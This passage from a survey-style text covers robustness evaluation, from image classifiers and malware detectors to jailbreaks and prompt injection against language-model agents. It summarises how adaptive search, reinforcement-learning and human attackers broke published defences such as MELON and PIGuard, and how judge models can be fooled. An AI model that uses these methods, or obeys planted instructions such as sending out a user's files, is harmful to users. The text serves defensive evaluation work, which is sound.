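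Real networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came close to this prediction. Adversarial training increased both the amount of noise a CIFAR-10 network could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. Training on noisy images also increased both.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result without assuming that the model is linear. If a model mislabels a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, at least half of all the copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This doesn't guarantee an error near the original image, because the distances are measured from the noisy copies.

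Random noise can also help to expose a bad defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that masked gradients, and none improved accuracy in noise. The developers of these defences could have run this test without designing a stronger attack. Failing it is a warning sign but not conclusive, because one adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits became more robust to small changes without becoming more accurate in noise.

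The connection is weaker for other corruptions. Under the most severe loss of contrast, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 55% accuracy, compared with 85% for the ordinary network. Natural shift is even further from the theory, which concerns noise added to a known image. ImageNetV2 consists of different photographs, so the low correlations there don't contradict the results for noise.

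Stronger evidence that adversarial training can help with natural shift comes from ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained network, which also had components for removing noise from its internal features, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points. Its relative robustness was 5.7 points, meaning that it did better on renditions than the model it came from, despite its lower standard accuracy. But across models, the correlation between robustness to attacks and effective robustness on ImageNet-R was only 0.30, so the benefit was not general.

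### Later comparisons

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared 55 ImageNet models, including ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same networks. The table gives the accuracies of both versions for an older network and a newer one.

| Test set | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ConvNeXt-B, ordinary | ConvNeXt-B, adversarially trained |
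|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 66.1% | 83.8% | 77.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.3% | 53.0% | 73.7% | 64.9% |
| ObjectNet | 17.9% | 9.1% | 26.3% | 16.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 35.4% | 40.3% | 51.3% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1% | 2.6% | 36.6% | 12.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that, for a given architecture, there is a trade-off between robustness to attacks and robustness to natural changes. The ImageNetV2 results support a narrower conclusion, because ResNet-50 lost 10.3 points on ImageNetV2 but also lost 9.8 on ImageNet itself. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from a general drop in accuracy. Most architectures also gained on ImageNet-R, though a Wide ResNet lost about two points.

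*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these comparisons, evaluated 326 ImageNet models and found no statistically significant correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to either corruptions or new domains. The 2020 finding about attacks therefore held with many more models and newer architectures.

The study by Hesse and colleagues does not settle whether the link between robustness to corruptions and robustness to natural shift was also weak among the models they tested. They report that most of the nine qualities they measured tend to improve together. However, their new domains were ImageNet-R, sketches and three sets of artificially altered images, such as silhouettes, and included no set of ordinary photographs like ImageNetV2. They also divided each model's accuracy on these images by its accuracy on clean images, which, unlike effective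 robustness, doesn't remove the advantage of a more accurate model.

The results for adversarial training follow the same pattern as the video tests. Across 11 networks, the average share of clean accuracy that a model kept on new domains was 0.60 before adversarial training and 0.63 after it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Average clean accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. Multiplying these averages gives a rough accuracy on new domains of 49% before adversarial training and 47% after it.

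Adversarial training also made the networks rely more on shape. On images whose shape and texture suggested different labels, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, the share of decisions that matched the shape rose from 29% to 72%. This may explain the gains on ImageNet-R, since a painting often keeps an object's shape but not its texture.

Models that are more robust to natural shift can be less robust to attacks. On new domains, 24 models that learn from images and text kept 100% of their clean accuracy, compared with 56% for ordinary classifiers built on the same kinds of network. Under attack, they kept 10%, compared with 18% for the ordinary classifiers.

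### Photographs selected because a model failed

Some test sets contain only unmodified photographs but are still selected using a model's mistakes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A by downloading labelled pictures for 200 ImageNet classes and deleting those that ResNet-50 classifiers got right. They also deleted any picture for which a classifier gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often each type of mistake could appear and chose clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter and 80 were selected for the final set.

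By their estimate, people label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. DenseNet-121, a network that played no part in the selection, manages about 2%.

Models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 rises steadily with their accuracy on ImageNet. For ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues found that the relationship bends sharply at ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, about what random guessing among its 200 classes would give. For more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A.

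The bend arises because the filter left only images that ResNet-50 gets wrong in ImageNet-A, removing most of the images that a weaker model would classify correctly. A stronger model can correctly classify some of the images that remain.

This kind of selection biases the comparison against the model used to select the photographs. Suppose models A and B each classify 80% of 1,000 photographs correctly and make their mistakes independently. If the test set contains only the 200 photographs that A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores about 80%. Selecting with B would reverse the scores.

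The results from Liu and colleagues show the same distortion. ResNet-50 has 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A, while VGG13, an older network that is 6.3 points less accurate on ImageNet, has 2.2%. Adversarial training seems to help ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, raising its accuracy to 2.6%, but it lowers ConvNeXt-B's accuracy by 24 points. ResNet-50 probably gains a little because the retrained network makes slightly different mistakes from the networks used to choose the pictures.

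Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the pictures also fool models that had no part in the selection, so they reveal weaknesses that many networks share. DenseNet-121's score supports this, since a network whose mistakes were independent of ResNet-50's would have done much better. For networks not used in the selection, ImageNet-A works like a transfer attack with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. A high score may therefore mean only that the network differs from ResNet-50, although a low score still shows a real weakness.

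A filtered test may not stay difficult either. SWAG, a test of common-sense reasoning about text, used similar filtering. When it appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new language model called BERT scored 86%.

### Attackers who choose natural inputs

An attacker can search for failures without modifying any inputs. In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) study how language models respond to ordinary-sounding prompts related in meaning to a harmful request. They call the difference between these prompts and openly harmful ones a "natural distribution shift", and contrast it with deliberately distorting prompts to get past safeguards.

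The prompts may be worded naturally, but the attacker chooses them to obtain a harmful answer and can adjust them based on the model's replies. This makes the test a query attack, even though it has no perturbation budget in the usual sense.

Ren and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 77.7% across six models released by 2024. That figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users would receive harmful answers, because ordinary users don't search for them. It also depends on how many attempts the attacker is allowed, which in this case was three conversations per harmful request, with up to five messages in each. For example, an attacker who succeeds in 40% of conversations would have a $1-0.6^3\approx 78\%$ chance of succeeding at least once in three independent ones. A report of such a test therefore has to state the limits on conversations and messages, which would be irrelevant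 for a random sample of ordinary conversations.

### Malware detectors outside the laboratory

Attackers can also benefit from a shift without searching. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied detectors that judge a program by what it does when it runs. Researchers usually train and test such detectors on recordings from sandboxes, isolated environments for running suspicious programs, but on a customer's computer the detector has to judge recordings made there.

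The table gives the approximate share of malware that the detectors caught when they were allowed to flag 1% of harmless programs.

| Training recordings | Test recordings | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Sandboxes | 95% |
| Sandboxes | Customers' computers | 17% |
| Customers' computers | Customers' computers | 49% |

The last two rows use the same kind of test data, so the 32-point difference between them comes from the training data. Part of the problem is that much malware stops early when it recognises a sandbox, so detectors learn that a short recording is a sign of malware, which isn't true on customers' computers. Techniques for handling distribution shift raised the two field results only to 22% and 52%.

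A detector's position in a security product also affects its results. Simpler checks, such as lists of known malware, run first, and the detector receives only what they fail to resolve. Kaya and colleagues found that allowing for this selection alone reduced the sandbox-trained detectors' result from 95% to about 60%. Suppose a detector would catch 950 of 1,000 malicious programs. If earlier checks remove 900 of them, including 890 that the detector would have caught, the same detector catches only 60 of the remaining 100, because most of the easy cases are gone.

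*The Limitations of Deep Learning Methods in Realistic Adversarial Settings*, a dissertation on the same problem, says attackers gain an advantage here "without deliberately perturbing inputs". Malware authors try to avoid scanners and sandboxes, but nobody in this comparison adapted a program to the detector under test, so the field results measure performance under a shift rather than resistance to attack.

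### Choosing the protocol

As the cases above show, how to evaluate a result depends on who or what selects the test inputs and whether that selection responds to the model under test, rather than on whether someone modified an input.

| Case | What selects the inputs | Does it respond to the model under test? | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | People repeating an earlier collection process | No | Natural shift: compare with ordinary models of equal standard accuracy |
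| Malware on customers' computers | Malware in circulation, then earlier security checks | No | Natural shift: sample only programs that pass those checks |
| ImageNet-A, for other models | Mistakes of ResNet-50 | Only through shared mistakes | Transfer: name the selecting model and leave it out of the ranking |
| Video frames | The worst neighbouring frame for each model | Yes | Worst case: check every permitted frame |
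| Ordinary-sounding prompts | An attacker who sees the replies | Yes | Query attack: state the goal, feedback and limits on attempts |

When test inputs are chosen based on the model's behaviour, measured accuracy usually depends on how good the search was, so the evaluator has to show that it was strong. The video tests avoid this problem because each clip has at most 20 neighbouring frames, and an evaluator can try them all to find the exact worst case for that clip. There are far too many possible prompts to do the same with them.

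When test inputs are selected without regard to the model, the evaluator needs a representative sample and a fair comparison model. Wang and colleagues' survey of world models also separates failures that arise without an attacker from deliberate manipulation, because the cause of a failure is otherwise hard to identify.

The right evaluation protocol can change even when the model doesn't. If malware authors obtain a copy of the detector and start testing their programs on it, last month's sample from customers' computers no longer represents the programs the detector will have to classify. The vendor then needs to test the detector against an attacker with the same access.

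## Threat models for defences of language models

A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and any documents it retrieves as one sequence of text. Anyone who writes part of that text can try to change what the model does. Researchers divide these attacks into jailbreaks and prompt injections, which need different threat models.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get something the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads while working for an innocent user. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are models that can use tools such as e-mail or a web browser. An agent that obeys the planted instructions may send the user's private files to the attacker.

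| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | An outsider, such as the author of a web page or e-mail |
| Who may be harmed | Mostly the public | Mostly the user |
| What the attacker controls | The user's messages | Some of the material that the agent's tools return |
| Correct response | Usually to refuse | To ignore the planted instructions and finish the user's task |

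He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, point out that an agent can avoid prompt injections by dropping the user's task, which doesn't solve the user's problem. They therefore report how often the attack succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack.

### Why perturbation budgets do not carry over

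For image classifiers, a perturbation budget rules out changes that would alter the correct label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that jailbreaks have no equivalent limit. A model should never give out harmful instructions, whatever the prompt, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to. Attackers can invent a role for the model, spread a request over a long conversation or add strings of nonsense, and researchers almost always allow all of these.

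Some threat models let the attacker alter the model. Retraining a downloaded language model is a serious attack, because someone who wants dangerous information from it doesn't mind damaging its other abilities. Allowing retraining would make little sense for an image classifier, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can easily ruin its accuracy.

Without a perturbation budget, evaluators can't check that attack success rises as the budget grows, or prove that no adversarial example exists within it, as they do for image classifiers. The number of attempts is the nearest substitute, because an attacker allowed 100 attempts can do at least as well as one allowed 10.

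The search is also harder because text consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words), so an attacker cannot change it in small steps, as PGD does with pixel values. And because there is no formula for harm whose gradient an attacker could follow, researchers often maximise a substitute, such as the probability that the model's answer begins by agreeing to the request. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting searches as extremely inefficient and close to random.

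### Judging whether an attack succeeded

An evaluator can score an attack on a classifier by comparing two labels, but scoring a jailbreak requires deciding whether an answer is harmful. Early studies searched the answer for set phrases, while most now use another language model as a judge. Rando and colleagues point out that many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing dangerous, and that attackers can fool the judge. People without expert knowledge also find it hard to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

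A defence can also look perfect because it misses the same harmful answers as the judge. Suppose 100 attacks produce harmful answers and the judge recognises 80 of them. If the defence blocks those 80, the measured attack success rate is 0%, although 20 harmful answers still reach the attacker.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) with four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed, which reduces errors that one judge makes alone but not errors that the judges share. The models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request hardly ever worked, and most successes came from attacks that revised their prompts repeatedly.

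The success of a prompt injection is easier to judge when the attacker wants a specific action. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent simulated office tasks and automatically checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task, the user's task or both.

Automated attacks can exploit a badly designed score. In one experiment in *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attacking model learned to earn high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it. Language models are known to echo repeated phrases, so these scores provided no evidence about the defence. The researchers therefore checked successful attacks by hand.

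### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, is the main study of adaptive attacks on language model defences. Most developers had tested their defences on static test sets, or with general-purpose attacks that used little computation and were not adapted to the defence. The study retested 12 defences with stronger attacks. It defines three levels of attacker access: white-box, black-box with the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens, and black-box with only the final text.

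At every level, the attacker has plenty of computing power, because the researchers wanted to know whether each defence worked at all rather than how hard it would be to break. In their view, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors does not provide the kind of security cryptography does.

In all four families of attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes some text, scores the result, selects the most promising attempts and uses them to write new ones. The families differ in how they do this.

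- **Gradient-based attacks** use gradients to choose which tokens to replace. The researchers consider these attacks unreliable for text and used one against only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to write attacks. It made five attempts per session, saw the target's response and a score after each, and ran 32 sessions for each case. Training then made high-scoring text more likely.
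- **Search** keeps a pool of earlier attempts. One language model rewrites them and another rates the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- **Human attackers** took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and \$20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and its use of tools.

The table gives the result for each defence. The rates are not comparable between rows, because the researchers followed each defence's original test procedure where they could.

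| Defence | How it works | Attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted material | Search | About 95% or more |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
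| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect attacks | Search | About 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret after reading the material | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
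| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers, for instance, reported 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, whereas the search succeeded 96% of the time. The new results came from applying known methods carefully to each defence, as researchers had done when they broke the image defences in 2018 and 2020.

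The attackers sometimes had more feedback than a real attacker would. The search attack on the detectors received each detector's confidence score, and some of the reinforcement learning attacks used the target's token probabilities. Someone who plants text on a web page may see neither. However, the competitors also broke every scenario they faced, using the agent's behaviour as feedback.

The researchers left out defences such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material. In most of their scenarios, the planted text could not change such a plan, so the attack was certain to fail. The study therefore provides no evidence against this approach. However, the approach suits only a limited range of tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do next.

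*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) explains why these designs need separate treatment. A warning in the prompt asks the model to ignore forbidden content, whereas a filter may remove that content before the model sees it. If $q$ is the share of cases in which the forbidden content still reaches the model, the total risk is

$$R=q\,p_{\text{open}}+(1-q)\,p_{\text{closed}},$$

where $p_{\text{open}}$ is the chance of a violation when the content gets through and $p_{\text{closed}}$ is the chance when it doesn't. Suppose a filter misses 10% of planted instructions, the agent obeys 30% of those it sees, and no other violations occur. The risk is then 3%. A warning leaves $q$ at 100%, so the model's behaviour is the only protection. But the 10% is itself a measurement, and an adaptive attacker will look for wording that the filter misses. If the filter misses everything, the risk rises to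 30% even if the agent is no more obedient than before.

### What knowledge of the defence is worth

Tests of MELON show how much an attacker gains by knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the material that the tools returned. If the agent takes one of the same actions in both runs, the material probably contains a planted instruction, because the user's request can't have caused the action in the second run.

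The search attack succeeded in 76% of cases against MELON on Llama-3.3 70B without using any information about the defence. By trial and error, it found text that triggered the harmful action only in the normal run. When the researchers gave the attacker a full description of MELON, the success rate rose to 95%.

Keeping the design secret would therefore have lowered the attacker's success rate by 19 points, from 95% to 76%. A test with an uninformed attacker would have shown 24% of attacks failing, compared with 5% once the attacker understood the defence. Even this uninformed attacker could send hundreds of queries, so the 76% does not apply to someone who has to send an attack without testing it.

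### People and automated search

The researchers compared human attackers with the automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, whereas the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries. This suggests that automated attacks alone could have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses.

The comparison is uneven because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario, while the search ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is therefore better evidence for using many different attackers than for the claim that a typical person outperforms the search. It also describes the automated attackers of 2025, and newer models may be better at finding attacks.

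The competition also shows that the success rate per submission can make a defence look stronger than it is. Participants produced 69 successful attacks against MELON, although only 0.0% to 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. Many submissions came from inexperienced people, whose failures lowered the success rate without making the system safer from experts.

### Later comparisons of fixed and adaptive attacks

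Several studies from 2026 confirm that attacks work better when they can adapt, but report very different success rates. The table compares these rates with the result for MetaSecAlign.

| Study | What the attacker faced | Limit on adaptation | Fixed attacks or first attempt | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | MetaSecAlign | 800 queries | 2% | 96% |
| He and colleagues | Several defences on Qwen3-4B | Six attack methods | 21.7% | 41.8% |
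| Jain and colleagues | Three leading models with no added defence | 15 attempts | 0–1% | 7.9–16.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 or 11 defences for web agents | 10 attempts | 78–81% | 92% |

He and colleagues compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive attack. The attacker knew everything about the defence except its secrets and could query the agent. Across the defences, the average success rate was 20.1 points higher for adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 11.5 points higher on Llama-3.1 8B.

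The two averages for Qwen3-4B come from different cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing time, ran the adaptive ones on only 40 cases from a subset they describe as vulnerable. Part of the 20-point gap may therefore come from the choice of cases. The adaptive rate is also lower than in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where the researchers chose, for each defence, an attack they thought likely to break it. The choice of target model may also contribute to the lower rate, since a small model can attempt the attacker's task without completing it.

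He and colleagues also propose a defence, RETA, which trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. Each of their six adaptive attacks succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases, and the averages for the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. These attacks are a better test than a static test set would be. Since people broke every defence they attacked in the 2025 competition, attacks by outsiders would be the natural next test of RETA.

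*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) introduces Security Arena, a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. For example, the attacker may try to get the other model to reveal a password or to approve a paper because of a forged review score. The attacker remembers its earlier attempts, but the defender does not. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for a total of 945 contests.

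On the first attempt, the attackers succeeded in 0.0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded in 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising when the contests ended. These rates are much lower than those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, partly because the attackers had 15 attempts instead of hundreds. Two of the three defending models were also more recent, and the attacking models sometimes refused to write attacks.

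More attempts would raise the success rate even if the attacker learned nothing from them. With a 1% chance on each attempt, 15 independent attempts would succeed about 14% of the time, which is close to the 16.8% for Gemini. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment on three scenarios, giving every attacker 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the responses, and in none when they could not, so in these scenarios at least, the gain came from learning.

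Another experiment varied the defending model's memory. Attackers succeeded in 57.4% of contests when the model started afresh and in 31.5% when it remembered the conversation. An evaluation should therefore state what each side remembers between attempts. A developer also can't assume that protection within one conversation will last if the attacker can open a new one.

Security Arena also helps explain why static test sets give low attack success rates. Jain and colleagues replayed the text from 62 successful contests. It worked again in 67.2% of trials against the same model, but in only 11.8% against the other two. A static test set usually contains attacks that people found on older models, so most of them may fail on a new model even if an attacker could find equally effective ones for it.

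*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on agents that use websites. The attacker adds a pop-up that looks like an ordinary notice, but its button leads to a harmful download or a page the attacker controls. The attacker knows how the defence works but not its parameters, and has 10 attempts to revise the pop-up. An attack succeeds only if the agent takes the final harmful action, such as typing into a fake sign-in page, before the defence raises an alarm.

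Adaptive attacks succeeded on average 91.87% of the time on agents that see only a screenshot and 91.99% on agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. With no defence, the original pop-ups had already succeeded 92.0% and 89.3% of the time. Most of the defences barely reduced the success of even these fixed pop-ups, so the high average for adaptive attacks is mainly due to weak defences and only partly due to the power of adaptation.

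Adapting the attack made a large difference where a defence had worked at first. SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious patterns in screenshots, reduced the success rate of the fixed pop-ups to 24.3% on screenshot-only agents, but the adaptive attack raised it to 78.3%. On the other kind of agent, the rate rose from 15.9% to 80.6%.

The fixed attacks in this study succeeded far more often than those in the other studies because they were new. Several of the same defences cut the success rate of an older set of pop-ups, which stated the malicious request openly, to nearly 0%. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks therefore depends on how familiar the fixed attacks are, and unfamiliar ones can succeed almost as often as an adaptive attack.

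### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can try again cares about the chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For a 2% chance per attempt and 100 attempts, this gives

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 1-0.133=86.7\%.$$

A defence that stops 98% of attempts would therefore fail against about 87% of attackers who try 100 times and 18% of those who try 10 times. To keep an attacker's chance of success below 2% over 100 attempts, the defence would have to stop about 99.98% of attempts.

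The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If an attack works 4% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the rest, its average success rate is 2%. But after 100 attempts, the attacker has succeeded in only about 49% of scenarios, because half of them were never vulnerable. An attacker who improves with each attempt, however, can do much better than the calculation predicts. The evaluator therefore has to measure success after several different numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from the first-attempt success rate.

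### Reading system cards

AI companies report prompt-injection results in system cards, which describe the tests of a new model. VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

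If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so every attempt failed in about a fifth of cases, and some cases must have been much harder than others. The gap between the two environments is larger than the effect of the safeguards, so a single figure for "Claude Opus 4.6" would be of little use to someone deciding where to deploy it.

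TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's per-attempt success rates for attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, which were about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect attacks. OpenAI calls an attack direct if the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and indirect if the attack's instructions arrive through a tool. Only the indirect figure describes prompt injection in the sense used here.

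The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained by having models compete with each other. It is probably stronger than a static test set, but its success rate per attempt does not show how often it would succeed if it could keep revising an attack on the same target. If attempts were independent and equally difficult, a 3.77% success rate per attempt would give about a 98% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and a 0.05% rate would give about a 5% chance. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's figures also do not estimate how often attackers succeed in real use.

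*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, October 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Its indirect failure rate of 2.87% is about a quarter lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which is an improvement if the two tests used equally strong attacks. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

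These three sets of figures answer different questions, as the table shows.

| Model | Reported result | Attempts behind the figure | What is needed to interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8%, rising to 78.6% | 1 and 200 | What the attacker knew, and whether later attempts used earlier responses |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% of indirect attacks | Rate per attempt | The same, and how many attempts each target faced |
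| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% of indirect attacks | Rate per attempt | The same, and whether the attacks matched those used on GPT-5.6 Sol |

Readers cannot rank the two companies from these numbers, because a rate per attempt and a rate after 200 attempts measure different things. The numbers are also for older models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November.

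Some system cards report different kinds of test separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate parts for static jailbreaks, jailbreaks over several messages and prompt injection. One of Anthropic's cards distinguishes between external testers, adaptive attackers and a live programme that rewards people for finding weaknesses. This helps readers avoid mistaking a low attack success rate on old prompts for resistance to someone who is trying to break the system.

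### Baselines for a language model defence

An evaluation needs the undefended model as a baseline, because a low attack success rate may have nothing to do with the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence added, so any defence tested on that model with that attack would have scored 0% even if it did nothing. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time on the same undefended model, high enough for a defence to produce a measurable drop.

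MetaSecAlign is a further-trained version of Llama-3.3 70B. In the study's own tests, the extra training reduced the success rate of the fixed attack from 35% to 5%, but reduced that of the search only from 100% to 96%. The search did need more queries, with the median number before the first success rising from 14 to 37.

A defence must also leave the agent useful. The next table shows results from *The Attacker Moves Second* for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo. Usefulness is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, and the median number of queries covers only scenarios where the search succeeded.

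| Defence | Usefulness | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard resisted the search best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. PIGuard and MELON both stopped every fixed attack, so they would have tied on security on a static test set, but the search's success rate was 18 percentage points higher against MELON. Spotlighting had almost no effect on any measure.

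Zhang and colleagues found a similar drawback when they trained a detector on their own malicious pop-ups. The attack's success rate fell from about 90% to zero, though apparently against the fixed pop-ups rather than newly adapted ones. But the detector raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for screenshot-only agents and 76.7% for the other kind of agent. It had largely learned to flag pop-ups whether or not they were malicious, and an evaluator who tested only malicious pages would not have noticed this.

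Evaluators can also use harmless inputs to correct the attack success rate. Alpay and Alpay pair each attack with a similar input that contains no planted instruction, then subtract the rate of forbidden behaviour on the harmless inputs from the rate under attack. If an agent reveals a secret in 12% of attacked runs and 5% of harmless ones, the attack accounts for 7 percentage points. They tested only two very small models, but the comparison would work for larger ones.

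A new adaptive attack should also be compared with a baseline of the same number of plain attempts with no learning between them, as in Jain and colleagues' experiment with attackers who had no memory. Without that comparison, an attack can look cleverer than it is merely because it tries more often. Evaluators of a defence should add skilled human testers who know how it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends that developers who can't afford a competition spend some time attacking their own defence by hand, and release it in a form that others can easily attack by hand too.

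## The strongest attacker or the most likely one

White-box tests assume an attacker who knows the whole defence and has ample computing power. Some security researchers object that few real attackers fit this description, and that preparing for those few takes effort away from defending against easier and more common attacks.

The main argument for assuming the strongest attacker is Kerckhoffs' principle, and companies do leak details of their systems. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes how Clearview AI, which provides face recognition to the police, exposed source code and security credentials on a misconfigured server. Anyone who found them could have downloaded information about the company's models and planned a white-box attack.

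Attacks also improve after developers publish a defence. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence must withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet, and a test against today's typical attacker can't show whether it will.

### Attackers who make large changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, inferred the rules shared by well over fifty papers on defences. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random example from the data and may change it only by a small distance. Many of these papers cited security as motivation, but Gilmer and colleagues concluded that most studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern.

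They looked for real situations in which someone would want to fool a model, and sorted them by what the attacker has to preserve.

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| An exact resemblance to a given original | None found |
| The content of a given original | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| An innocent appearance | Getting past face recognition while guards watch |
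| A message or function | Sending spam or malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone |

An attacker may benefit from a change that is hard to notice, but if that doesn't fool the model, the attacker can make a visible change or start from a different input. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture, because viewers don't mind. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of visibility, because shifting an image by one pixel is barely noticeable but produces a large pixel distance.

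Papers on defences often mention a stop sign with tiny alterations that fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Either works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Cars also have to cope with missing signs when there is no attacker.

The usual white-box attacker therefore knows everything about the model but can change the input only slightly. Robustness to this attacker doesn't imply robustness to someone who knows less about the model but can change the input more. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this on the best defended classifier of handwritten digits at the time. An attack that altered only the background, leaving the digit legible, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Another attack drew a line at a random angle across the image and needed a median of only six queries to cause an error.

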